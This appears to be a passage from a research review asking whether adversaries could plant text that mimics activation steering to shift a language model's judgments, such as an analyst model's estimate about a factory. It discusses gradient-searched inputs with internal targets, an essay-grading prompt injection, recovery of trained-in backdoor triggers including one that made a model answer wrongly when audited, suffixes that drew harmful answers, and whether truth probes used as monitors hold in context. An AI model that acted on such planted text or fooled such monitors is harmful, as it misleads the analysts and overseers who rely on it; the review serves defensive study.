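Nobody has fitted the equation to a case like the factory, so these figures are only illustrative. An estimate of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, which have a natural logarithm of −0.85. Adding 1.25 gives +0.40, which converts back to 60%. The 1.25 is the natural logarithm of 3.5, the factor by which the odds had to change in the original example.

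Steering, text or a combination of the two could supply the shift. If a is 0.5, steering at a strength of 2.5 adds 1.25. If γ and α are both 0.5, between six and seven planted passages add the same amount. The adversary can't steer the analysts' model, but on this account enough text would bring the estimate to the same figure.

How much the estimate moves depends on where it starts. The table applies the same shift of 1.25 to six starting points.

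| Estimate before | Estimate after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 28% | 18 |
| 30% | 60% | 30 |
| 50% | 78% | 28 |
| 90% | 97% | 7 |
| 99% | 99.7% | 0.7 |

A small push changes a probability p by roughly p(1 − p) times the size of the push. That factor is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 1%, so the same push moves an undecided model about 25 times as far as a nearly certain one. A push of only 0.2 raises an estimate from 48% to 53%, which would turn a "probably not" into a "probably". People also want assessments most when a question is close.

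Percentage points are therefore a poor unit for comparing steering results. When Panickssery and colleagues raised the average probability of a hallucinated answer from 54% to 78%, the log-odds rose by about 1.1. The same increase in log-odds would have raised a 5% probability to only 14%, and the vector would have looked much weaker.

The equation also gives the number of planted passages needed to push the factory estimate past 50%. With the invented values above, the adversary would need three, or eight if the deployer steered its own model the other way by 0.5 in log-odds. Bigelow and colleagues see such predictions as useful for safety, since a model's behaviour might change abruptly once the context passes a threshold.

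The calculation in the illustration holds only if the model's written estimates follow its underlying belief, and this needs separate evidence. The experiments measured the probability the model assigned to the words "yes" and "no", but the factory estimate is a number the model writes down. These can differ, since a model can be almost certain to write "30%".

### Prompting as a change in activations

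A prompt also changes a model's activations, and researchers can measure that change in the same terms as steering. Heyman and Vandeputte do this in *Steer Like the LLM*. They take a response that the model wrote under an added instruction, for example to be sycophantic, and run the model over the same response with and without the instruction. At each token they compute

Δ = (activation with the instruction) − (activation without it)

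The prompted activation is then r + Δ, which has the same form as the steered activation r + λv. This is true of any prompt by definition. Δ would amount to ordinary steering if it had the same direction and size at every token, but its size varies a great deal. Sycophancy instructions had strong effects at the ends of sentences and at points where the response could become more or less sycophantic, and hardly any effect on many tokens in between.

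Heyman and Vandeputte trained interventions to imitate Δ, using one direction per layer and a small function that sets the strength based on the activation. They expressed the remaining error as a fraction of Δ, so 0 is a perfect imitation and 1 is no better than leaving the model alone. For comparison, they measured how far apart the activations were under different instructions that asked for the same trait. From the tenth layer onwards, the best intervention for sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B came closer to the prompted state than another instruction asking for sycophancy did.

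Given that result, exact equality seems like the wrong test, since two instructions with the same purpose would differ by even more. Conventional steering, which added a constant vector at one layer, did much worse. The error at that layer rose above 1, meaning the steered activations were further from the prompted ones than the unsteered activations were. The error fell below 1 in later layers, which suggests that the model partly corrects for unusual activations.

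Still, Heyman and Vandeputte started from a prompt and looked for an intervention to match it, whereas an adversary with a steering vector has to look for a matching prompt. Every prompt has a Δ, but a given vector need not be the Δ of any prompt, so steering can reach states that text doesn't. Text can also have effects that simple steering doesn't capture. Their method struggled with some instructions about the format of an answer. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of such instructions when they were in the prompt, but only 71.9% with the best trained intervention instead.

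Zhu and Zhu proved that changing one token's activation can reproduce the effect of an added prompt token on a single attention head. They also found that the match gets worse as conditions differ more from those they built it for. In OLMo 3 7B, the error also tended to grow with the number of tokens in the prompt, and a planted report would have hundreds of tokens.

In other experiments, Zhu and Zhu found that steering only the last token of the prompt, or the first few tokens from there, often kept much of the control that steering throughout the response gave. In one example, the model wrote "Sorry" after this brief steering and went on to refuse the request without further steering. Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the steering created a lasting internal state or the model simply continued from its own first word. If the model's own words account for most of this lasting control, part of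 what researchers call the effect of steering is an effect of text.

### Similar behaviour by different means

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu call the Bayesian account a useful abstraction but deny that steering and examples are equivalent mechanisms. If no prompt produces a given steered state, there may be no series of examples that takes the model through the same internal steps. They compare the account with earlier theories that models learn from examples in a prompt by a form of gradient descent. Those theories worked in idealised settings but were hard to confirm in real models.

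Their evidence is the experiment in which adding examples brought the Llama model's behaviour closer to the steered behaviour but moved its activations further from the steered ones. But it measured distance across the whole activation, which includes differences that may be unrelated to the behaviour.

Suppose an activation has two numbers and only the first affects the judgment. Steering moves it from (1.0, 0.8) to (2.5, 0.8), and a long prompt produces (2.5, 5.0). The prompted state is 4.2 away from the steered state, while the original was 1.5 away. Yet the prompt reproduces the steered judgment exactly, by changing the same number. Mishra and colleagues would have recorded a growing distance in this case too, so their result is consistent with both a shared mechanism accompanied by other changes and a separate mechanism.

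Context apparently does more than move the activation along a fixed line. When Bigelow and colleagues recomputed their steering vectors with examples already in the context, the direction changed sharply with just one example. The new vectors also worked less well than the original when scaled to the same length.

Steering and prompting don't always have the same effects, either. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared them on several kinds of behaviour, scoring how strongly the intended trait appeared. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.9. For imitations of public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. The paper's explanation is that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't easily supply knowledge that isn't already active. If so, steering may be a fair stand-in for text that makes a model over-agreeable, but a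 worse one for text that gives it a detailed false picture of a factory.

### How close would be close enough

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Mishra and colleagues show that even when steering succeeds, there may be no prompt that produces the same internal state. Bigelow and colleagues show that, for simple two-sided concepts, the average effects of steering and context add up on one scale. But their equation can't predict the effect of text from steering results alone, because steering experiments give only a and b, and finding γ and α requires testing text. Someone who accepts the Bayesian account therefore still has to measure the effects of steering and text separately, as Mishra and colleagues recommend.

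What remains is to find out how near text can get to a steered state. For an honest prompt s and a candidate prompt s′, a natural measure is

d = ‖r(s′) − (r(s) + λv)‖ / ‖λv‖

The measure d is 0 for a text that reproduces the internal state exactly and 1 for a text that gets no closer to it than the honest prompt does. Researchers could search for readable texts with a low d and compare the best of them with the typical gap between paraphrases, as Heyman and Vandeputte did for prompted states.

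They would also need to count only the parts of the activation that affect the judgment, because differences like the second number above are irrelevant. One way to check that they have the right parts is to copy them from the run with the planted text into a run on the honest reports, and see whether the estimate rises to 60%. They might have to copy them at several layers, because later layers could partly undo a change made at only one.

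The test should include related questions. A model that treats the factory as a missile plant should also give a lower probability that the factory makes only tractor parts. A text that raises only the stated probability of a missile plant might not change the answer about tractor parts, and an analyst who asked both questions would notice the contradiction.

A comparison across many texts would settle whether knowing the direction helps an adversary decide what to write. It helps if the texts that bring the model's internal state closer to the steered state also shift its judgment further, on questions the researchers didn't use to choose the texts. If the texts that corrupt the judgment come no closer to that state than the ones that fail, the adversary could have done as well by watching the model's answers.

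## Have inputs aimed at internal targets changed judgments?

Inputs aimed at internal targets have changed a model's judgments in at least one experiment. Yamamura and Ganguli (2024), in *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades*, searched for text that pushed a model's activations towards a pattern they had linked to top marks. When they added this text to the end of student essays, the model gave the essays higher marks. Other researchers have used similar searches to make models less sycophantic, to look for triggers that someone had trained into a model, and to imitate a steering vector. None of those experiments used a truth or sycophancy direction to make a model less truthful or more sycophantic, so the essay-grading experiment is the closest to the factory case.

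### Searching for text with an internal target

The searches share one general idea. The researcher chooses a quantity q that depends on the model's activations, such as how far an activation lies along a truth direction, and looks for a text t with a high value of

q(t) − μ·u(t)

Here u(t) measures how unnatural the text is, usually by how improbable its tokens are on average under a language model, and μ sets the penalty. The search often ends in gibberish if μ is zero, and returns fluent prose that barely changes q if μ is very large.

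Text can change only by whole tokens, so a researcher can't adjust a word slightly and see whether q improves. Instead, a program uses gradients to estimate which replacement tokens at each position would raise the score. It tries a batch of these, keeps the best text and repeats the process. The researcher needs the model's weights to calculate the gradients, but not to use the finished text.

Gradient methods can also target the model's output, such as the probability that its answer begins with certain words. Comparing an internal target with an output target shows whether knowing what the activations represent helps. Comparing either one with a method that uses only text shows whether having the weights helps.

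### Features, stories and hidden triggers

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) assembled 715 tasks for testing such searches. They tried an existing gradient method that penalises unnatural text and two new versions of it. In one version, GPT-4o occasionally rewrites the candidate texts to make them more natural. In the other, a second model keeps the words that contribute most to the target and replaces many of the others.

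The first group of tasks involves writing text that activates a given sparse autoencoder feature as strongly as possible. The set has 205 features, and the detailed results cover 102 of them, all from Gemma-2-2B. Among texts within a set range of naturalness, the three gradient searches beat GPT-4o on 97% to 99% of the features compared. On average, the searches' texts activated a feature 3.1 to 3.8 times as strongly as the strongest example from ordinary text, compared with 0.45 times for GPT-4o's texts.

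GPT-4o had a description of each feature and the passages that activated that feature most, but it received no score for its attempts. The searches therefore had the advantage of feedback as well as gradients. GPT-4o could also be misled by the descriptions. One did not make clear that its feature responded mostly to the numeral 1, and GPT-4o wrote text for the wrong concept.

The limit on naturalness was also loose. Graham and colleagues based it on text written by people, but at the upper end of the range, the average token is about as hard to predict as one drawn at random from 8,000 tokens. They say existing methods still don't produce text fluent enough for practical safety work.

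The second group of tasks is closer to changing a judgment. Each story has one sentence that the search may rewrite, and the aim is to change the word the model predicts at the end. In one story, economic experts assess a politician's healthcare plan, and the search has to make the model predict that they find it "rash" instead of "sound". GPT-4o beat the basic gradient search on 87.5% of the stories and the GPT-4o-assisted search on 83.3%. It was told which word to aim for, but the GPT-4o that assisted the search was not.

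An adversary also knows what it wants the model to conclude about the factory. The story results suggest that a good writer may do better than a gradient search when someone can describe the goal in words. This applies less to features, because their descriptions are often vague or wrong.

The healthcare story also shows that a search can raise a word's probability without changing the model's assessment. The search filled the sentence with words about illness, which made "rash" more likely as the name of a skin condition, not as a judgment that the plan was hasty. When Graham and colleagues inspected 20 stories, the basic search had simply inserted the target word in 8 of them, and the assisted search had done so in 2.

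The third group of tasks uses models with hidden triggers. Some of them answered science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a password. Graham and colleagues aimed the search at the wrong answers and checked whether it recovered the password. It found a one-token password in 5.1% of cases, compared with 2.5% for an older search that had no penalty for unnatural text. Neither search found a password of two or three tokens.

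Longer passwords are hard to find because part of a password has no effect. If a model responds only to three words together, a text with one of them produces the same answer as a text with none, so the results don't show whether the search is getting closer. Searches on models that had learned to drop their refusals in response to a password also found only single-token passwords. Sometimes they produced the behaviour another way, such as by changing the question.

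Another model gave wrong answers when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it. A search for text that would make the model answer wrongly never produced anything resembling those logs. Graham and colleagues then trained a probe to detect the trigger in the model's activations and searched for text that would move the activations in the probe's direction. The resulting text was much closer to the real trigger and made the model answer wrongly in nearly 100% of cases.

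This is the best evidence in *ContextBench* that searching with an internal target can find text that searching with an output target misses. The internal target probably helps because the probe's score can rise as a text becomes more like an audit log, even before the model's answers change. But Graham and colleagues had trained the weakness into the model, and they needed examples of its trigger to train the probe. An adversary with such examples could already cause the fault by reusing one. The search would still help an adversary who needed new wording, but the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary model has a comparable weakness.

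### The essay grader

Yamamura and Ganguli used a general-purpose model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and did not implant a weakness in it. The model marked high-school essays from a public collection. Its prompt contained the marking guidelines, an example essay for each possible mark, the essay to be marked, and then a reminder of the task, which is a common precaution against instructions planted in the essay. The model had to write comments before giving a mark.

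They first tested whether the activations indicated the mark before the model wrote anything, including the comments that were supposed to lead up to it. For each combination of essay question and prompt, the model marked about 1,500 essays, eight times each. They then trained a readout, which works like a probe, to predict the distribution of marks from activations in the middle of the network. On new essays, the predicted average marks correlated with the actual ones at about 0.8 to 0.9. A readout using activations from the end of the essay did almost as well as one using activations from the end of the whole prompt.

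The readout has a separate direction for each possible mark. The direction for the top mark was similar across two essay questions and two prompts, although the top mark was 6 for one question and 3 for the other. It therefore seems to reflect a high assessment rather than a particular numeral. Yamamura and Ganguli averaged the four top-mark directions and searched for a short text that, placed after an essay, would push the model's activation along the average.

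Ten searches each produced a candidate. The researchers used the marks the model gave to choose the best three and remove unnecessary tokens, so the final texts came partly from an internal target and partly from trial and error on the output.

All three raised marks on essay questions and prompts that weren't used in the search. An adversary who doesn't know how the analysts word their question would need this generality. The best text also raised marks on other models, including Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and two closed models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It tended to work less well on the larger of two models from the same family. All these models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

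The attack consistently raised marks that were already fairly high, but it had less effect on low marks and sometimes lowered them further, so it was also unreliable for the students most likely to want it. The measure of success was how much the added text changed the mark, not how far the mark was from a human examiner's. On the two questions used to develop the attack, the model had marked the better essays more harshly than human experts did, so part of a gain on a good essay could bring its mark closer to the right one.

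The texts were half-readable fragments of English that asked for praise or said the work was perfect. A teacher who read to the end of the essay would notice them. All three also contained a word near the beginning that chat formats use to label the speaker. Removing this word greatly weakened the attack on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Yamamura and Ganguli suggest that the word leads the model to treat what follows as coming from the person who set the task, not from the student. They tested this by training two versions of Llama-3.1-8B in the same way, except that one used a label that never appears in ordinary text. The attack was much weaker on that version. When they replaced the praise in the three texts with words of the opposite meaning, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave lower marks.

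The search started from a direction for high marks and produced something close to an ordinary prompt injection. Someone who knew how chat formats work might have written a similar text by hand, and the reversed version shows that people can adapt the text without another search. Yamamura and Ganguli didn't compare their texts with handwritten ones, so the experiment doesn't show how much using the activations helped.

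They didn't run a search aimed at the output either. They argue that such a search would suit this task badly because forcing the first words of the answer could break the required format, which an attacker may not know. An internal target avoids this problem because the activation comes before the answer. The argument is reasonable, but JudgeDeceiver, the gradient attack on judge models described earlier, succeeded by aiming directly at the judge's choice. An internal target may therefore have the greatest advantage when a long explanation comes before the verdict.

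### Prompts that make a model less sycophantic

Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) made the missing comparisons in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, though for a defensive purpose. They looked for short prompts that would suppress sycophancy, hallucination and a preference for immediate rewards over larger later ones. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

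Their first method computes a difference-of-means vector v for the unwanted trait and searches for a prompt that moves the activation away from it. If r is the activation after the model has read the question and the prompt, the quantity to maximise is

q = −(r · v) / ‖r‖

The dot product r · v is large when r extends far in the direction of v. Dividing by the length of r prevents the search from succeeding just by changing the activation's size. The second method uses the same objective but builds v from the sparse autoencoder features that differ most between examples with and without the trait.

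Each test question had two or more possible answers, and the score was the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the unwanted one. The table averages the three models' scores.

| Method | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Short-term reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 80.2 | 51.5 | 55.7 |
| Handwritten instruction | 74.2 | 46.9 | 45.3 |
| Steering vector | 71.2 | 48.3 | 48.8 |
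| Gradient search aimed at the output | 62.7 | 48.8 | 49.3 |
| Repeated rewriting by GPT-4o | 60.8 | 44.5 | 37.0 |
| Gradient search aimed at a trait vector | 54.4 | 45.9 | 37.2 |
| Gradient search aimed at a vector built from features | 56.8 | 45.6 | 36.8 |

Inputs aimed at the trait vector worked better than inputs aimed at the output in eight of the nine combinations of model and trait, all except sycophancy in Gemma. When Saini and colleagues replaced the trait vector with a random one, sycophancy stayed at about 80%, so the trait vector's direction contributed to the improvement. This supports the claim that someone who already has the weights can benefit from knowing what the activations represent.

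The benefit over an attacker without the weights looks much smaller. In the rewriting method, GPT-4o criticises a prompt in ordinary language, revises it and keeps the versions that work best. This method averaged 47.4 over the three traits, compared with 45.8 and 46.4 for the two internal methods. It was behind on sycophancy, roughly level on short-term reward and slightly ahead on hallucination. The differences on hallucination are especially uncertain because the methods apparently weren't all tested on the same number of questions. Most percentages in the first three rows fit a test of 138 questions, while most of those for the searches and GPT-4o fit one of 164.

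The sycophancy scores also need careful interpretation. On Llama and Qwen, the internal methods brought them to within one point of 50%. Saini and colleagues treat 50% as perfect neutralisation because the model neither follows nor opposes the user systematically. But a model that ignored the question and always chose the same letter would also score 50% if the sycophantic answer had that letter half the time. Some of the prompts named the letter of the other answer, and Saini and colleagues acknowledge that this may shift the model's choice without changing its reasoning. They checked that the prompts hardly affected general language prediction, but this doesn't show whether the models still answered the questions on their merits.

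Prompts built from features seem to have had a less trivial effect. They made words of direct agreement less likely and words such as "however" more likely. This fits a more critical stance, but it could also be a change in phrasing.

Most of the successful prompts were unreadable mixtures of words, symbols and several languages. Starting the search from an ordinary sentence gave better results. In one case, the search turned a request to consider objective evidence into a plain suggestion to proceed step by step, and unwanted answers fell from 72.1% to 59.4%. Such a search can therefore find normal-looking prompts, but the least readable ones generally had the strongest effects.

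All the prompts that targeted a trait were meant to reduce it. An adversary could change the sign of q and search for prompts that make the model more sycophantic, and Saini and colleagues warn that others could adapt their method to elicit harmful outputs. But success in one direction doesn't guarantee success in the other, as the sycophancy vector for Llama 2 13B showed. Without the prompts, the models also chose the sycophantic answer 72% to 86% of the time, which left less room for an increase.

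Prompts aimed at the random vectors did make the models worse in one respect, raising the average hallucination score to 69.1% from 51.5% without a prompt. An adversary who only wanted more errors might therefore do well with text unrelated to truthfulness, but would find it harder to cause particular errors this way.

Saini and colleagues did not test whether a prompt found on one model works on another. They note that the vectors and features are specific to each model, so an adversary would at least have to find new ones for each new target.

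### Text that imitates a steering vector

A more direct test of whether text can replace steering is to aim the text at the steered activations themselves. Akar (2026) did this in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis from ETH Zürich, for answering in German and for complying with harmful requests. Neither behaviour is a judgment, but the experiments bear on how close text has to come to a steered state.

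The method adds a steering vector at the formatting tokens between the user's prompt and the model's answer, and records the resulting activations r* at four layers. It then removes the vector and searches for a suffix that minimises

Σ ‖r(prompt with suffix) − r*‖²

where the sum covers the four layers and all the formatting tokens. The objective has no penalty for unnatural text. By Mishra, Khashabi and Liu's results, the sum should almost never reach zero, so the question is whether a small distance is enough.

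Suffixes aimed at an internal target usually made the models answer English prompts in German. With a separate suffix for each of 30 prompts, Gemma-2-2B answered in German 86.7% of the time, close to the 90% that steering achieved at the same tokens. The other three models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, did so 97% to 100% of the time. A gradient search aimed at producing a fixed German sentence succeeded only 36.7% of the time on Gemma-2-2B and 83.3% on Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 96.7% for the internal target on Qwen3-1.7B. Akar tried only one German sentence as the output target and notes that others might have worked better.

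The results for refusal were weaker. According to a classifier that judged whether answers were harmful, inputs aimed at the internal target drew harmful answers from Gemma-2-2B on 6 of 22 requests, compared with 3 for inputs aimed at the output target. For Qwen3-1.7B, the counts were 9 with the internal target and 11 with the output target. With the internal target, Gemma avoided the usual refusal phrases on 20 of the 22 requests, so in most cases it stopped refusing but still didn't give a harmful answer. The steering vector produced harmful answers only half the time, which limited what inputs imitating it could achieve.

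Akar's suffixes were originally unreadable, and he tested whether another model could make them readable. He searched for a single suffix that worked across 20 prompts, then had GPT-5.5 rewrite it. The rewritten suffix produced German answers 70% of the time on Gemma-2-2B and 93% of the time on Llama-3.2-3B.

Rewriting halfway through the search and then continuing worked even better. On new prompts, the success rate for Gemma-2-2B rose to 96.7%, from 73.3% without rewriting. When transferred to the larger Gemma-2-9B, the rewritten suffix succeeded every time, compared with 5% for the unrewritten one, though the two were tested on different sets of prompts. For refusal, rewriting mostly made no difference or made the results worse, and transfer to Gemma-2-9B stayed at 10% or less by the stricter measure.

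An attacker doesn't need a search to make a model answer in German, because anyone can ask for German. The large improvement from rewriting may come from GPT-5.5 recognising the suffix's purpose and expressing it more clearly. If so, the part of the suffix that transferred best to other models was its ordinary meaning, not its precise effect on the first model's activations.

If a steering direction helps an adversary decide what to write, texts that come closer to the steered state should also change the behaviour more. Akar's results are mixed. During the search for a German suffix, the distance to the steered state fell as the text improved. But rewriting the text halfway through raised the success rate without noticeably changing the final distance, and the distances for German and refusal looked similar even though their success rates were very different. Akar concludes that matching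 the activations is a useful guide to the behaviour but doesn't guarantee it.

He also ran the test in reverse, measuring how each of the 30 German suffixes changed Gemma-2-2B's activations and using the average change as a steering vector. Adding this vector without any suffix produced German answers 66.7% of the time at its natural strength and 80% at double strength. For this behaviour, the text and the steering vector apparently worked through partly similar changes.

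Akar also reproduced the German steering with soft tokens, the freely chosen vectors that Mishra and colleagues had tried. At a lower steering strength, soft tokens succeeded 96.7% of the time on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 53.3% for real tokens. Mishra and colleagues may therefore have failed with soft tokens because of the behaviour or the search they chose. But the effect disappeared when Akar converted his soft tokens to the nearest real ones.

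### When a feature moves and the judgment does not

Several of these searches achieved their internal target without necessarily changing the model's conclusion. Sparse autoencoder features are especially prone to this. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily small edits change these features. It used a gradient search to replace or add a single token in short texts, such as news headlines and film reviews, given to Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B.

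In the main results, for Gemma2-9B, a single token left only 20% to 30% of the original text's most active features still among the most active. When the search aimed to make the features resemble those of an unrelated text, it nearly doubled the overlap between the two sets. Most attempts to switch individual features on or off also succeeded, except when the target was among the features least active to begin with. Some of those may never respond to any input.

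The edits had changed the features considerably, and Li and colleagues then checked whether the model's own activations had changed as much. They trained probes to recognise a general property of each text, such as whether a headline was about business or a review was positive. The edits increased the share of texts in which the probe missed the property by at most 4.5 percentage points, and in several cases not at all, so the information was still in the activations.

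Non-adversarial edits can also change which features are active. When GPT-4.1-mini replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap in active features fell by about 30%. None of the individual features that Li and colleagues had selected switched on or off, but they had selected the most and least active ones, which are the hardest to switch. Less extreme features could well be more sensitive.

A small calculation shows how a feature can change so easily. Suppose an activation has two numbers, only the first of which affects the factory estimate, and a feature's strength is

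0.6 × first number + 0.8 × second number − 1.2

with negative results set to zero. For the activation (1.0, 0.8), the result is 0.04, so the feature is on. If a synonym changes the activation to (1.0, 0.7), the result is −0.04 and the feature switches off. The first number is still 1.0, so the estimate stays at 30%.

The model also doesn't use the autoencoder's features to produce its answer, so changing a feature affects the answer only if the underlying activation changes in a way that later layers use. A feature labelled "weapons production" might switch on because a report mentions a film about arms dealers, without raising the model's confidence that the factory makes missile parts.

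A very high value can also be misleading. The searches in *ContextBench* drove some features to several times their normal maximum. A direction that predicts a judgment over the normal range may not predict it so far beyond that range, just as steering degrades a model's answers when the vector is too large. In the essay grader, the marks rose along with the readout, which showed that the readout still predicted the judgment. For a feature or a truth direction, researchers would have to show this by measuring the model's actual assessment.

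### What the experiments leave untested

Together, the five papers cover a range of internal targets and outcomes but omit most of the combinations an adversary would care about.

| Internal target | What the search changed | What none of these papers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Readout of an essay's mark | Marks, mostly upwards | Probability estimates or summaries based on many documents |
| Sycophancy vector | Agreement with the user, downwards | An increase in agreement, or an increase limited to false claims |
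| Hallucination vector | False answers, downwards | An increase in false answers |
| Individual sparse autoencoder features | The features themselves | A change in an assessment |
| Steered activations | Language and refusal | Truthfulness, sycophancy or confidence |
| Probe for an implanted trigger | Science answers, from right to wrong | A weakness that nobody had trained into the model |

None of the papers placed the text in one document among many, where the other documents would also influence the judgment. In the essay grader's prompt, the added text came near the end, followed only by a short reminder. Text in report 17 of 40 would be followed by 23 more reports and would still have to influence the estimate.

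Saini and colleagues' experiment would be the easiest to extend. Reversing the sign of their objective would show whether prompts aimed at an internal target can make a model more sycophantic. The comparison between the gradient search and GPT-4o's rewriting would be fair if both had the same limits on attempts and readability. Testing the prompts with the answer letters swapped would show whether they had changed the model's deference to the user or just its preference for a letter.

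## Do directions for truth and belief keep their meaning in context?

An adversary with a copy of the model can find a truth direction using short statements already known to be true or false. But the deployed model will read the planted text among forty reports, below an analyst's instructions and perhaps in the middle of a long conversation. If the direction represents something else in that context, a text designed to push the model towards "true" could have no effect or push it towards "false". Defenders have the same problem, because a probe used to monitor a model for falsehoods also depends on a direction found in other text.

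### When an internal state counts as a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like, and a state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** the state matches the truth on subjects the model should know well.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and ignores wording. A model that marks "the factory makes missile parts" as true should mark the negation as false and treat a paraphrase the same way.
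- **Uniformity:** one method of reading the state works across subjects, from cities to arithmetic to factories.
- **Use:** the model draws on the state when it decides what to write.

No single criterion is enough. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that classified common facts with over 80% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the researchers added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". Coherence alone is also too weak, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could be coherent. Researchers can test whether the model uses a state by editing it and checking whether the answers get worse. The truthfulness steering described earlier provides some evidence of this kind.

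An adversary depends most on uniformity, which means that a model represents truth the same way across subjects. If a model uses the same line for two subjects but swaps the true and false ends, Herrmann and Levinstein count that as two ways of reading the state, so the direction is less belief-like. They leave open whether a model's beliefs must also stay stable during a conversation. New information should change some beliefs, so a change alone doesn't show that the state wasn't a belief.

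Other researchers infer beliefs from behaviour instead. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) used the answers a model consistently gives. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examined decisions about kidney disease screening, a game of hidden roles and forecasts of social science experiments. It concluded that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting what highly capable models do in such settings, and that their stated probabilities measure it fairly well. Incoherence is less of an obstacle than it might seem, since *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' measured beliefs were rarely exactly coherent but generally needed only modest adjustments to become so.

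On the behavioural view, an adversary changes the model's belief if they raise its factory estimate to 60% and get it to reason accordingly, regardless of what happens to any direction. This also fits the Bayesian account, where we infer a model's beliefs from the probabilities of its answers. The internal criteria matter to someone who wants to use a direction as a target or a monitor.

### Truth directions across subjects and tasks

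Some truth directions carry over to new material. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared published truth probes with a classifier that used only the wording of each statement. When both were trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish translations, the wording classifier scored 0.49, about the same as guessing, while the probes for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.97. The probes must have picked up more than vocabulary. But when the probes were trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, the smaller model's probe scored 0.07, which means it got nearly every statement backwards, and the larger model's probe scored 0.55.

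*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports a similar reversal that depended on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" separated true and false sentences of this kind almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, however, it ranked negated sentences almost exactly backwards, and it handled both kinds only in the middle layers. For arithmetic, and for counting how many cities in a list belong to a country, truth directions appeared later in the network and generalised less well. Weighing forty reports is probably more like these tasks than like recalling where Paris is. Telling the model to assess whether a statement was correct also changed the directions, and an analyst's prompt would normally contain a similar instruction.

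Sycophancy appears to be an exception. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that truth probes carried over well between most kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and ethics, but failed on sycophantic lying. The training that turns a model into a chatbot moved sycophantic lying even further from the other kinds. An adversary who wanted an over-agreeable model would therefore need a direction for sycophancy itself, and a general truth probe might not detect the change.

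### Reversals during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a direction keeps its meaning within a single context, mainly using Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions about basic science and about the model itself, with "yes" correct for half of them. They presented each question once with each answer, as though the model had replied, and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They fitted a logistic regression to 90% of the questions to find a direction separating factual from non-factual answers, and checked it on the other 10%.

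To follow the direction through a conversation, they added the questions at different points and computed

margin = Σ [φ(question, factual answer) − φ(question, non-factual answer)]

where φ is the regression's score for an answer and the sum covers all the questions in a set. Suppose the factual answer to one question scores 2.0 and the other answer scores −1.5. The question adds 3.5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1.0 and 1.2, it subtracts 2.2. A negative total means that the direction now places the wrong answers on the factual side.

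A simple prompt produced a negative margin. The user declared "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer, and the script then showed two questions with wrong answers. The direction reversed even for science questions that the prompt hadn't mentioned. It might therefore have been tracking the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. To separate truth from the expected answer, Lampinen and colleagues refitted the direction on data that included opposite-day versions of the questions, still labelled by their real answers. The new direction had to mark facts correctly whether or not the prompt called for falsehoods.

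They then replayed two scripts that Gemma hadn't written. One was a published conversation about whether a model is conscious. In the other, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin along the refitted direction stayed roughly the same for general facts but became negative for questions about the topic of each conversation. The percentages of questions the model answered correctly changed in much the same way.

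| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness script | After chakras script |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | 0% |

The chakras result is clearer than the consciousness result, because the right answer about a model's consciousness is open to dispute. The general facts were stable partly because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer by its performance on those facts in several prompts, including the conversations. But the contrast between the general facts and the topic questions also appeared throughout the later layers.

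The reversal was similar when the model wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. Whether the text was framed as a story or a conversation mattered more than who wrote it. The direction barely moved after a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. It moved somewhat further after a story about a conscious model also called Gemma, but much less than after the conversations. The effects were a little weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, although the smaller model may be worse at following long contexts.

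The experiments cover only a few conversations. They also measure the activations after the answer was in place, so they can't show that the model used this direction to choose its answers, as Herrmann and Levinstein's fourth criterion requires.

### Probes that track something other than truth

Tests of lie detectors suggest why a direction might reverse. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, which answered either as a normal assistant or as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the same model said as an assistant. Eight probes from earlier work mostly seemed to perform well at first. But every true answer came with the assistant's prompt and every false one with a character's, so a probe could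 succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers under the character's prompt.

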